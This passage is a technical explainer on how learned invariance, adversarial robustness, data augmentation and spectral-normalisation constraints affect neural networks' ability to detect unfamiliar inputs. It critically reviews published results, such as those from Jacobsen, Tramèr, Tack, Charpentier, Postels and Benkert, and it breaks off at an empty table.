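Bisimulation distance removes irrelevant variation without asking a designer to list it. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced it in 2004 for Markov decision processes, which are environments described by states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar states. In a common form, the distance satisfies

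d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

R is the reward, P(s, a) is the distribution over next states, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance from state s′ to state t′ is d(s′, t′).

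The distance appears on both sides of the equation. To calculate it, we can start with d = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the process converges to a single answer.

Suppose the mower can drive forward or wait, and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches its charging dock, after which nothing more happens. Let γ be 0.9, and compare a state one step from the dock with a state two steps away. If the mower drives forward from the first state, it earns 1 and finishes. If it drives forward from the second, it earns 0 and is then one step away. The rewards differ by 1, and the finished state and the one-step state are also 1 apart, because driving forward earns 0 in one and 1 in the other. The distance between the one-step and two-step states is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

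Two camera frames with the mower in the same place, one under a clear sky and one under clouds, are at distance 0. Every action earns the same reward in both. The clouds move the same way whatever the mower does, and the next states again differ only in their clouds. Starting from d = 0, every round therefore gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. By the same reasoning, all frames of the noisy television are at distance 0 from one another.

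When this distance between two states is d, the best total rewards obtainable from them, discounted by γ, differ by at most d. An extractor that merges states at distance 0 therefore loses no information that matters for reward.

In 2021, Amy Zhang and colleagues used the idea to train representations in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. Their encoder learns to make the distance between two feature vectors equal to the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the predicted next features. They tested it on simulated control tasks with unrelated videos playing in the background. An encoder that learned this exactly would be invariant to the background and would preserve distances perfectly, because the background does not affect the distance.

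### What the reward leaves out

Suppose two frames are identical except that one shows a bird's nest in the grass between the mower and the dock. The mower drives over the nest without slowing down, and it is rewarded only for reaching the dock, so every action earns the same reward in both frames. The next states may differ in whether the nest is intact, but the reward doesn't depend on that either. As with the clouds, the distance between the frames is 0, so a detector that used this distance would never call the farmer about the nest.

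The guarantee still holds, because the nest doesn't affect the rewards. The disagreement is over whether the reward includes everything the farmer cares about. If it does, the nest is a nuisance like the clouds. Otherwise, bisimulation distance ignores things that matter to the farmer because the designer left them out of the reward.

The farmer could add a penalty of 5 for driving over a nest. The two frames would then be at least 5 apart just before the nest, and at least 5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.6, twenty steps earlier. But the farmer would have to think of nests beforehand. A designer who lists changes that should count as zero distance, such as shifts of the picture, must also think of them beforehand, though such a list does not depend on the reward.

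Learning the distance from data adds two problems. Zhang and colleagues compare states only under the actions the agent currently takes, so two states that differ only in the effects of other actions can get the same representation. And if the agent has not yet received any reward, complete feature collapse, where every frame maps to the same vector, fits the training target perfectly.

Using this distance to detect novelty is also circular. The distance between a new state and a familiar one depends on the rewards and next states that follow from the new state, which are unknown because the state is new. The encoder has to predict them from the picture. If the training data contained no nests, the encoder has no examples from which to learn that a nest matters, even if the reward includes a penalty for nests.

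## What can learned invariance hide from a network?

A distance built from rewards does not reflect the bird's nest because the designer left nests out of the reward. Similarly, class labels specify which pictures a network should treat alike, but the network can fit them while discarding information that a person would consider essential.

### Why the training loss allows it

Suppose half the training pictures show cows, always on grass, and the other half show sheep, always on bare rock, so the background alone determines the label. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. Its derivative with respect to that class's score is p − 1. Once the network has learned the background well enough to reach p = 0.999, the derivative is only −0.001, so there is little pressure to learn the animal's shape.

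Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made this argument in terms of mutual information I, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They split what a network computes from a picture x into the class scores s and everything else, n. If the two parts together lose nothing, then for the label y

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s) = I(y; n) + I(y; s | n),

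where the bar means "given". In the example, the label carries 1 bit. Scores that reflect only the background already hold that bit, so I(y; s) = 1. Training with cross-entropy aims to raise I(y; s), which is now at its maximum. The shape of the animal can stay in n, where the classifier never uses it. When the farmer photographs a sheep on grass, the network calls it a cow.

The argument shows that a network can omit the shape under this loss, but not that every network will. Since p never quite reaches 1, a network can still lower its loss a little by also using the shape.

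### Pictures with identical scores

To see what trained networks ignore, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that is invertible up to its last step. The network turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first few as class scores and ignores the rest. The researchers could therefore combine the scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another, run the network backwards, and get a new picture with exactly the scores of the first.

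Each new picture looked like the one that supplied the ignored numbers. On ImageNet, almost any picture could be changed to show the content of another class while all 1,000 class scores stayed the same. The network's accuracy was ordinary for the time, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% to 30.4% for two common networks and 24.7% for a better one. Gradient descent found similar pictures for a standard ResNet, with approximately equal scores.

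Some of this is unavoidable, because a network that reduces a photograph to 1,000 scores must give many different arrays of pixels the same scores. A perfect classifier would also do this, but only for pictures of the same thing. The finding is that pictures with the same scores can show different things.

Any uncertainty measure that depends only on the class scores, such as softmax entropy, has the same value for both pictures. But in the invertible network, the ignored numbers still differ between the pictures, because otherwise running the network backwards could not recover both. A detector that used those numbers could in principle detect the change.

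### A loss that keeps class information in the scores

Jacobsen and colleagues proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from n, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. In the example, the main network would have to remove the animal's shape from n, and since the network is invertible, the shape would have to go into the scores. They prove that if n holds no information about the label, the scores keep all the label information, even when the pictures change. The proof assumes that the change does not make n informative about the label, either alone or combined with the scores.

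On the MNIST handwritten digits, the new loss barely changed the main classifier's error rate (0.38% against 0.39%). After ordinary training, the second classifier had an error rate of 0.34%, so the discarded numbers identified the digit as well as the scores did. With the new loss, its error rate rose to 27.7%, and Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the label information from n. But guessing would give an error rate of 90%. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, n must still have held at least 1.6 of the label's 3.3 bits, so the theorem's condition was not met.

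They also tested the loss on digits with a planted cue that disappeared or became random in the test pictures. The table gives the error rates on those pictures. All three networks made almost no errors on the training data.

| Planted cue | ResNet | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel whose position encodes the class | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
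| Background texture that matches the class | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports improvements of up to 38 percentage points, but that figure comes from comparing the new loss with the ResNet. With the same architecture, the improvement is 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the texture. Both are large, but the error rates are still high for a dataset on which ordinary classifiers make almost no mistakes.

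The remedy is also limited for novelty detection, because it protects only information about the labels in the training set. If a network is trained to separate cows from sheep, the features that distinguish a horse from a cow may be useless for that task. The second classifier then isn't trained to detect those features, and the network can leave them in n.

### Ignoring small changes

Engineers often train classifiers to ignore small changes, because an attacker could otherwise alter a picture imperceptibly and cause a wrong answer. They usually want the predicted class to stay the same whenever the picture changes by less than some ε. Choosing ε requires a way to measure distance between pictures, which raises the problems that pixel distances have.

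*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A digit classifier first sets every pixel above 0.5 to white and every other pixel to black, which makes it very robust to small changes in brightness. But if strokes of brightness 0.45 are added to turn a 1 into a 4, a person sees a 4, while the classifier's output doesn't change. The strokes fall below the threshold, so the black-and-white image is exactly the same as before.

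They then searched for such changes automatically. They altered test digits as little as possible to make them resemble a digit of another class, then asked 40 people to read the results. Altering about 25 of the 784 pixels changed people's reading in roughly half the cases. They report that networks trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep the original label.

Their results are mixed. On the digits that people now read differently, an ordinary network agreed with people 54% of the time. Three robust networks did worse, at 27%, 38% and 47%, but the other two scored 56% and 58%. In a test that changed every pixel by up to 0.3, the ordinary network scored 0%, so the robust networks could not do worse.

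*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer comparison. The table shows how often networks agreed with people on digits that had been altered so that people read them differently.

| Change to the digit | Ordinary network | Five robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 27% to 58% |
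| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8% to 27% |

In the first row, the robust networks have the same figures as in 2019, while the figure for the ordinary network rose from 54% to 80%. How much worse the robust networks do therefore depends heavily on which ordinary network they are compared with. The samples are also small, since the automatic search changed people's reading of only 55, 21 and 37 digits out of 100 for the three rows. The paper's own networks, trained with increasing ε, give stronger evidence, because their agreement with people fell as ε rose.

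The researchers also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 could not alter its answer. The guarantee held, and on 100 altered digits the network gave the original label 96% of the time. But people read many of these as different digits, and agreed with the network on 63% of them. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, people agreed with the network 12% of the time, about the level of guessing.

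Changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.4 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.4 × 28 = 11.2. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, a distance of at most √20, or about 4.5. A distance limit large enough to include every change of 0.4 per pixel therefore also includes some changes that turn one digit into another.

### Why no ε works for every picture

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the task if any two inputs of one class are closer together than two inputs of different classes. If the distance isn't aligned, some input x is at distance ε* from an input of another class and farther from an input of its own class. A network that ignores only changes smaller than ε* may still misclassify that farther input, while one that also ignores changes larger than ε* will miss a change of class.

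They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task. With such a distance and just one labelled example of each class, any new input is closest to the example of its own class, so copying the label of the nearest example always gives the right answer.

This makes it less likely that a distance-preserving network could start from a semantic distance. If someone could write down a distance that put every cow closer to every other cow than to any horse, the farmer could tell cows from horses without a network. A less demanding distance may still help, since a detector only has to rank most of the unfamiliar pictures above most of the familiar ones.

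Robust networks can ignore real changes and still score well on ordinary tests because, as Tramèr and colleagues explain, test pictures are usually as tidy as training pictures. In MNIST, for example, the digits are centred and straightened, and the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. A classifier that relies on this cue can resist small changes very well, although the cue has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

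Their results concern the predicted class, and features can behave differently. They cite an opposite finding for robust networks, where it is hard to find two inputs that people label differently but have nearly the same class scores. Training a network to ignore small changes may therefore make its decisions less trustworthy and its representation more useful for detecting novelty.

### How augmentation teaches a network to ignore orientation

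Engineers can use data augmentation to control directly what a network ignores. Suppose they train a network to read digits, showing each training digit upright or upside down with equal probability and always keeping the original label. This is harmless for 0 and 8, which look much the same either way, but an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. If the two shapes are exact rotations of each other, a picture that looks like a 6 comes equally often from an upright 6 and an upside-down 9.

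If the training digits are rotated so that a 6 and a 9 look the same, the best prediction for either is 50% "6" and 50% "9". If all ten digits are equally common, accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The network's uncertainty about 6 and 9 resembles aleatoric uncertainty, because more digits augmented in the same way will not reduce it. But the engineer created this ambiguity by rotating digits that were unambiguous when upright.

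The error is at least visible in this case, because the training accuracy is poor. Now suppose that the training data contain no 9s, and that the reader should flag a 9 as unfamiliar. The labels no longer conflict, so the reader can fit the training data perfectly. If its extractor h has become invariant to the half-turn R, then for an upright 6

h(9) = h(R6) = h(6).

The digit reader confidently classifies a 9 as a 6. No score based on these features can separate 6s from 9s with an AUROC above 0.5. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because detecting it would take labelled 9s.

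The strength of an augmentation matters too. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes teaching a network that a digit and a slightly rotated copy are the same, and warns that augmentations must preserve the meaning of the input. A 6 turned by 20 degrees is still a 6, and Jacobsen and colleagues treated rotations of up to 20 degrees as safe in their search for altered digits.

### What rotation costs in practice

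Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on photographs in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They used contrastive learning without labels, treating altered copies of the same picture as similar pairs. They then froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them for each of two tasks: identifying the object in a photograph from among 100 ImageNet classes, and determining which of four orientations the photograph was in.

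| Training | Which way up | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentations | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| With random rotation added | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| With rotation, in separate output spaces | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation removed much of the information about orientation, but some remained, since accuracy was still above the 25% expected from guessing. It also slightly reduced accuracy at naming objects, probably because most objects are usually photographed the same way up.

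The last row shows the paper's own method. The network has a shared body and several outputs. One output must ignore all the augmentations, and each of the others must remain sensitive to one of them, so the shared body has to keep the information about rotation. Colour and fine detail matter when naming species, and a larger version of the method that treated colour changes and rotation in this way raised accuracy at naming 1,010 species from 36.2% to 46.1%.

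Which invariance helps depends on the test. The network trained with rotation was more accurate than the standard network on photographs of objects at unusual angles (34.2% against 29.2%) but less accurate on corrupted photographs (42.7% against 48.2%). Randomising textures raised accuracy on corrupted photographs to 51.3% but hardly changed it on unusual angles.

### Treating altered pictures as unfamiliar

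Augmentation can also make a network sensitive to a change instead of invariant to it. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) treated rotated copies of a picture as different pictures, so training pushed their features away from the original's. The network also learned to predict each copy's rotation. To score a new picture, they compared it with the nearest training picture in feature space, in each of four orientations.

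They trained on one class of CIFAR-10 at a time and treated the other nine as unfamiliar. The table gives the average AUROC for each alteration when training used it in each of the two ways. Without any of these alterations, the AUROC was 0.879.

| Alteration | Network learns to ignore it | Network learns to treat it as different |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.765 | 0.943 |
| Shuffling parts of the picture | 0.731 | 0.907 |
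| Random noise | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Blur | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Blanking out a patch | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Edge filter | 0.850 | 0.883 |

The detector ranked a familiar picture as more unusual than an unfamiliar one 12% of the time. This rate rose to 24% when the network learned to ignore rotation and fell to 6% when it learned to treat rotated pictures as different. Part of the improvement came from the scoring, because a simpler score that used a single view made this error about 9% of the time on the same network (an AUROC of 0.913).

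A simple classifier on the features reached 90.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 90.5% for the standard contrastive network. When trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, the detector also identified house numbers as outliers, with an AUROC of 0.998. Density models had assigned these house numbers higher likelihoods than new photographs.

With digits, this method would train the reader network to treat an upside-down 6 as unusual, and the network would probably then flag a 9 for the same reason. But for 0 and 8, the method trains it to separate nearly identical pictures. Tack and colleagues found this problem with photographs of textures, which look much the same at any angle. Treating rotated copies as different made detection worse, while treating copies with random noise added as different improved it.

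They suggest choosing which alterations to treat as different by training the standard network and then measuring how well it already distinguishes altered pictures from originals. Rotation was the easiest alteration to detect, with an AUROC of 0.852, and also the most useful one to treat as different. But the result depends on the training pictures. Treating rotation as different also makes the detector flag rotated pictures of familiar objects, so if a storm tilts the farmer's camera, a picture of an ordinary cow could trigger a call.

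### Newer comparisons

These experiments used small networks, and later experiments have not produced a general rule. *TS-OOD* (2025) tested out-of-distribution detection on time series, such as sensor readings, with contrastive learning. On one dataset, the average AUROC was 0.76 when the augmentation changed the size of the signal and 0.61 when it added jitter. The ranking of augmentations varied a lot between datasets. The best augmentation overall had an average AUROC of only 0.634, so none of them made the detectors reliable.

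*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares ImageNet classifiers trained with different recipes, many of which differ in their augmentations. Average detection scores for the augmentation recipes were mostly between 84 and 90 out of 100, but each average had a spread of about ten points. The recipe therefore appears to affect detection scores less than the test conditions do.

### Generalisation needs invariance

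The main defence of invariance is that a network cannot generalise without it. Suppose a digit can move by up to 3 pixels in each direction, turn by up to 20 degrees either way in steps of 5, and have one of five stroke widths. A single drawing then has 7 × 7 × 9 × 5 = 2,205 versions. A network that treated every difference as important would need training examples near each version, while one that ignores position, small rotations and stroke width can learn from a single example.

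Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a network invariant to some transformations effectively deals with a smaller space of inputs, which helps it generalise. They cite work in which a measure of this invariance predicted performance on unfamiliar kinds of data where other measures failed.

Detection depends on invariance too. When Tack and colleagues stopped teaching their standard network to ignore cropping, its AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.557, barely better than chance. It fell to 0.788 when they stopped teaching the network to ignore colour changes instead, and to 0.784 for conversion to grey. The loss from cropping is nearly three times the loss from wrongly ignoring rotation, and the other two losses are slightly smaller than the rotation loss. Sensitivity can also be harmful. When Xiao and colleagues gave a classifier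 extra features that responded to texture, its accuracy on corrupted photographs fell from 48.0% to 44.1%.

The loss that Jacobsen and colleagues propose as a remedy still leaves the network invariant to some values. Networks trained with this loss and with cross-entropy ignored the same number of values, but changing those values altered only a digit's style with the new loss, while with cross-entropy it could turn any digit into any other.

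The reply is correct, and it changes the question from how much invariance a network should have to which invariances. For the digit reader, the answer differs between classes within a single task, since a half-turn is harmless for 8 but not for 6. Labels can correct a bad choice only for classes in the training set, but novelty detection has to work on classes missing from it. A designer whose data contain only 0, 1, 6 and 8 will see no loss of accuracy from making the network invariant to half-turns, and a method that learned its symmetries from the same data could make the same mistake. A bi-Lipschitz constraint would keep some distance between a 9 and a 6 without anyone having to foresee the 9, but it would also do so between different drawings of the same 6.

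## Does enforcing distance preservation help detection, and what does it cost?

Enforcing distance preservation keeps a 9 apart from a 6, but it also keeps apart different drawings of the same 6. It is unclear from theory whether the benefit outweighs the drawback. The main tests date from 2022 to 2024 and used networks with roughly 60 million parameters or fewer, so their results may not apply to newer models.

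A fair test has to isolate the constraint. SNGP adds both a cap and a Gaussian process output layer to a residual network, which already has shortcuts. If SNGP detects unfamiliar pictures better than the ordinary network, the improvement could come from the cap, the output layer or both.

### Shortcuts and caps

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared three versions of the same feature extractor: one without shortcuts, one with shortcuts, and one with both shortcuts and spectral normalisation. They tested each with two output layers, DUE's Gaussian process and the one from NatPN (natural posterior network), which estimates the density of the features and treats high density as strong evidence for the prediction. They tuned the spectral normalisation cap on validation data and chose 4 for DUE and 5 for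 NatPN. The lower bound for residual blocks needs a cap below 1, so it doesn't cover these networks, and any benefit must come from how the cap changes training.

Charpentier and colleagues began with two blobs of points at the same height in the plane, the kind of test in which van Amersfoort and colleagues had seen features collapse. Features collapsed in a network without shortcuts, and adding shortcuts prevented this. Networks that also had loose caps behaved much like the one with shortcuts alone, because a cap has no effect if the weights never reach it. Charpentier and colleagues therefore attribute the prevention of collapse mainly to the shortcuts. This fits the measurements of Smith and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks without normalisation passed the test of coarse distances as reliably as the capped ones.

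The image experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Camelyon, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Spectral normalisation improved the detection of unfamiliar images on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made no clear difference on CIFAR-100 and Camelyon, and the gains varied from one unfamiliar dataset to another. The constrained classifiers were also less accurate on altered versions of familiar images, such as coloured digits and mildly corrupted photographs. The results appear only in plots, which show the direction of these effects more clearly than their size.

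### Why keeping colour hurt

Charpentier and colleagues made the coloured digits by giving each grey MNIST digit three colour channels and setting one to zero, which turns a white digit yellow, magenta or cyan. The networks had trained only on grey digits.

Turning a white digit yellow is a big change in Euclidean distance. If the digit has 100 white pixels, removing the blue channel moves it by √100 = 10. Changing 20 pixels in all three channels moves it by at most √60, or about 7.7, and 20 pixels were enough for Tramèr and colleagues to turn a 3 into a 5. A network that preserved Euclidean distance would place a white 3 farther from a yellow copy of itself than from that white 5.

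Suppose the extractor keeps a feature a that records the difference between the red and blue channels. It is 0 for every grey digit. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the weight connecting a to a class score is proportional to a, so it is also 0, and the weight stays at its random starting value. (Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was so weak in this experiment that it would have shrunk the weight by less than one part in ten thousand.) Now suppose a yellow 3 has a = 5. If the random weights for "3" and "8" are −0.2 and 0.3, the score for "3" falls by 1 and the score for "8" rises by 1.5. The classifier may then classify the 3 as an 8, which could not happen if the extractor had discarded colour.

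Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task might introduce spurious correlations. Here colour cannot correlate with the label, because it never varies in the training data, so untrained weights seem a more likely cause.

A Gaussian process could do better. If the extractor kept colour in its own coordinate, a yellow digit's similarity to every training digit would be multiplied by the same factor, exp(−a²/2l). All the class scores would shrink together, so the predicted class would stay the same and the confidence would fall. Keeping colour therefore need not reduce accuracy, as long as the extractor doesn't mix it with shape.

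Part of the trade-off comes from the choice of test data. On MNIST, the coloured digits used to test classification were also among the unfamiliar images in the detection test. A yellow 3 counted as a success if the classifier called it a 3, and also if the detector flagged it as unfamiliar. A network that ignored colour completely would classify coloured digits as well as grey ones, but its AUROC for detecting them would be 0.5. Camelyon has the same problem, because the images from the shifted test set appear in both tests.

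### More data instead of a constraint

Pretraining had a clearer effect than the constraint. Charpentier and colleagues pretrained a residual network either on CIFAR-100 alone or on ImageNet, then trained it with DUE's output layer to classify CIFAR-100. The table shows the AUROC for detecting four kinds of unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
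|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.788 | 0.922 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles (STL-10) | 0.796 | 0.896 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon) | 0.756 | 0.973 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose at the same time, from 76.4% to 82.4%. The STL-10 result calls for some caution because its pictures came from ImageNet, so the pretrained network may have seen some of them. That concern does not apply to the house numbers or the tissue images. Faces were the exception, and more data didn't help with them.

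Training a network to distinguish a thousand kinds of object encourages it to keep many features that a CIFAR-100 classifier could drop. This requires no Euclidean constraint, and the network can still ignore changes that are irrelevant to classifying objects.

### Does the uncertainty follow the errors?

Detection tests reward a network for flagging anything from another dataset. The farmer also cares whether the network is uncertain about the pictures it gets wrong. Postels and colleagues measured this with a score called rAULC, the relative area under the lift curve. It starts by sorting the predictions from least to most uncertain. For each fraction q, let F(q) be the accuracy on the least uncertain fraction q of the predictions, and let A be the accuracy on all of them. Then

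AULC = (average of F(q)/A over all q) − 1,

and rAULC divides this by the AULC of a perfect ordering, which puts every wrong prediction last. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is what random ordering gives on average, and a negative score is worse than random.

Suppose the farmer's network labels four pictures and gets one wrong, so A is 0.75. If the wrong one is the second most uncertain, F takes the values 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 and averaging gives 1.14, so the AULC is 0.14. The perfect order has an AULC of 0.25, which makes the rAULC about 0.56. If the network had been most certain about its one mistake, the rAULC would have been −1.44.

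Postels and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images and on versions of those images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. They also trained networks to label every pixel of midday street scenes from a driving simulator. The test scenes ran from midday until the sun was 5° below the horizon, and included increasingly heavy rain.

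| Method | rAULC, corrupted CIFAR-10 | rAULC, driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy of an ordinary network | 0.708 | 0.818 |
| SNGP | 0.766 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.441 | −0.038 |

On CIFAR-10, SNGP's uncertainty predicted errors better than softmax entropy did, and DDU's was much worse. In the driving scenes, DDU was slightly worse than random ordering. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy, but in the simulator the two were nearly equal, with softmax ahead by 0.005.

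DDU and SNGP both use spectral normalisation, so the cap alone cannot explain the gap between them. SNGP derives its uncertainty from its predictions, while DDU derives it from the density of the features, regardless of which class the network predicts. If dusk moves a road's features far from the training data, DDU reports high uncertainty even when the network still labels the road correctly. Perplexity similarly flagged business reviews that the film-review classifier handled well.

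Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU's density to measure epistemic uncertainty and kept softmax entropy for ambiguous inputs, so the density alone is expected to miss errors from other sources. But a density that varies with the light would still send many of the farmer's correctly labelled cow pictures to a person.

### Does a stronger constraint help?

Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraint. They trained small networks on upright MNIST digits, tested them on digits rotated by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20, and computed the correlation between regularisation strength and rAULC. For comparison, they included MIR, which trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features as well as to classify it.

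| Correlation | DUQ | DDU | SNGP | MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson (linear) | −0.83 | −0.30 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Spearman (rank order) | −0.83 | −0.43 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The sign of a correlation may not mean the same thing for every method. In DUQ and MIR, a larger setting means a stronger constraint, so a stronger gradient penalty went with worse uncertainty in DUQ, and a stronger reconstruction term went with better uncertainty in MIR. In DDU and SNGP, the setting is the cap, and a smaller cap means a stronger constraint. Postels and colleagues note this beside their plots but don't say whether they reversed the sign before computing the correlations.

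If they did, a tighter cap improved SNGP's uncertainty and worsened DDU's. If they used the raw cap, the effects were reversed. Either way, tightening the cap had opposite effects on the two methods, so the result doesn't support a general rule that tighter caps improve uncertainty.

The two coefficients may also be partly noise. The search grid for the cap had 11 values. If each correlation was computed from 11 points, chance would produce one as large as 0.58 about 6% of the time and one as large as 0.30 more than a third of the time. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In plots of detection with clothing and unfamiliar handwritten characters, Postels and colleagues saw no clear influence of the constraint's strength on DUQ, SNGP or DDU.

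The test's design further weakens the evidence. The networks were multilayer perceptrons with three hidden layers of 100 units, and the description mentions no shortcuts. Without shortcuts, spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances but doesn't stop it from shrinking them. Even with shortcuts, the whole network could not be bi-Lipschitz, because the first layer reduces 784 pixels to 100 numbers. For SNGP and DDU, the experiment probably varied only smoothness. Rotation is also an awkward test, since a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, but a network that calls it a 9 is marked wrong.

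Postels and colleagues suspect that the weak relation arises because Euclidean distance means little for images. The comparison with MIR supports this less than it seems, because reconstruction methods commonly measure error by the squared difference between pixels, which is also Euclidean. Charpentier and colleagues, who used that error, found that stronger reconstruction helped classify coloured digits but did not help on corrupted CIFAR pictures. In their blob test, reconstruction did not prevent collapse. This makes sense because both blobs sat at the same height, so a network could discard the height of every point and still reconstruct the training points with a small error. The loss does not cover points elsewhere in the plane.

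### The argument from compression

A more general case against the constraint comes from information theory. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, start from the view that a good representation h keeps everything the input X reveals about the label Y and as little else as possible. In symbols, training looks for the h with

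the smallest I(h(X); X) among those with I(h(X); Y) = I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information. Suppose the farmer's pictures come in four equally common kinds: cows by day, cows by night, sheep by day and sheep by night. The kind of picture carries 2 bits, and the label needs 1. The ideal representation keeps that 1 bit and merges day with night. A representation that preserves distances has to keep all four kinds apart, which takes 2 bits. Benkert and colleagues conclude that preserving distances helps when those distances carry information about the label and opposes learning otherwise.

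The conclusion is sensible and agrees with the earlier result that tight bounds are useful when the nuisance change is smaller than the meaningful one, but the argument for it is weaker. To rewrite the learning problem in terms of distances, the proof assumes that the network preserves every distance exactly. Distances in feature space then equal those in input space, so the mutual information between them is the same for every such network and training has nothing to minimise.

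The argument still fails without the assumption, because mutual information does not depend on scale. Suppose the network shrinks the distance between day and night pictures by a factor of a million, but not to zero. The four kinds of picture remain distinct, so the representation still carries 2 bits, yet for practical purposes it is invariant to lighting. The earlier twelve-block network, which put the night-time cow 0.007 from the daytime one, is an example. Mutual information falls only when the network merges inputs completely, which a bi-Lipschitz map cannot do. The argument therefore restates the proof that exact invariance and a positive lower bound are incompatible. It does not estimate the harm from the loose constraints that SNGP and DDU use. Benkert and colleagues themselves used a cap of 3 for SNGP.

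The theory that learning requires compression is also in dispute. It draws heavily on a 2017 paper by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, who reported that networks compress their inputs during training. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that this depended on the activation function, that networks with ReLUs generally did not compress, and that they saw no causal link between compression and generalisation. The invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues is also evidence against the theory, because it discarded no information before its last step and was still about as accurate on ImageNet as common networks of the time.

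### Removing data at random and unevenly

Benkert and colleagues tested their conclusion on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer residual network, trained with and without spectral normalisation. On the full dataset, spectral normalisation raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4%. It also helped when they removed training images at random, so a smaller training set did not by itself make it harmful.

They then made the classes uneven. They removed 80% of the training pictures but no test pictures from some classes, and 90% of the test pictures but no training pictures from an equal number of others. The cap still helped when only a few classes were uneven, but it clearly reduced accuracy when many were.

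Benkert and colleagues explain that an uneven training set contains more information that is irrelevant to the task, which the cap forces the network to keep. There may be another explanation. In the extreme case, with 50 classes of each sort, only 5,000 of the 30,000 training pictures come from the scarce classes, but 5,000 of the 5,500 test pictures do. Accuracy in this test is therefore mostly accuracy on classes with 100 training pictures each. To separate a scarce class from a similar common one, a network may need to stretch small differences, which a cap limits. Both networks had shortcuts and differed only in the cap, so the experiment cannot show whether the harm came from preserving irrelevant distances or from too much smoothness.

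The constraint did better in a second set of plots, where an ordinary network was overconfident and spectral normalisation brought its uncertainty closer to its accuracy at every level of imbalance. The farmer might accept a few more wrong labels in exchange for better warning of them, but the plots don't measure how well the network detects new kinds of animal.

Benkert and colleagues compared ordinary networks with SNGP on the extreme uneven dataset, using house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures. With 50 layers, SNGP raised the AUROC from 0.747 to 0.783 but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 45.8%. With 101 layers, it left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.748 against 0.751) and lowered accuracy from 49.8% to 44.1%. Both 50-layer SNGP scores varied a good deal between runs, so the improvement in detection could be due to chance.

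### Reported gains and later runs

The developers of these methods reported better results. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot test, SNGP detected unfamiliar requests better than plain BERT without losing accuracy, and the cap accounted for part of the gain. Mukhoti and colleagues claimed in 2021 that a single network with DDU could estimate uncertainty better than ensembles.

Even in its developers' experiments, the cap did not consistently help. When Liu and colleagues scored novelty by distance to class centres in CIFAR-10 networks, the cap barely changed the AUROC of an ordinary network and lowered that of a network with a Gaussian process output. The cap's clearest gain on its own was in BERT, where pretraining had already shaped the distances.

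Other groups got mixed results with SNGP and DDU. Benkert and colleagues trained SNGP and ordinary residual networks of three depths on balanced data. The table gives each network's accuracy and its AUROC for detecting house numbers.

| Training data and depth | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SNGP | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
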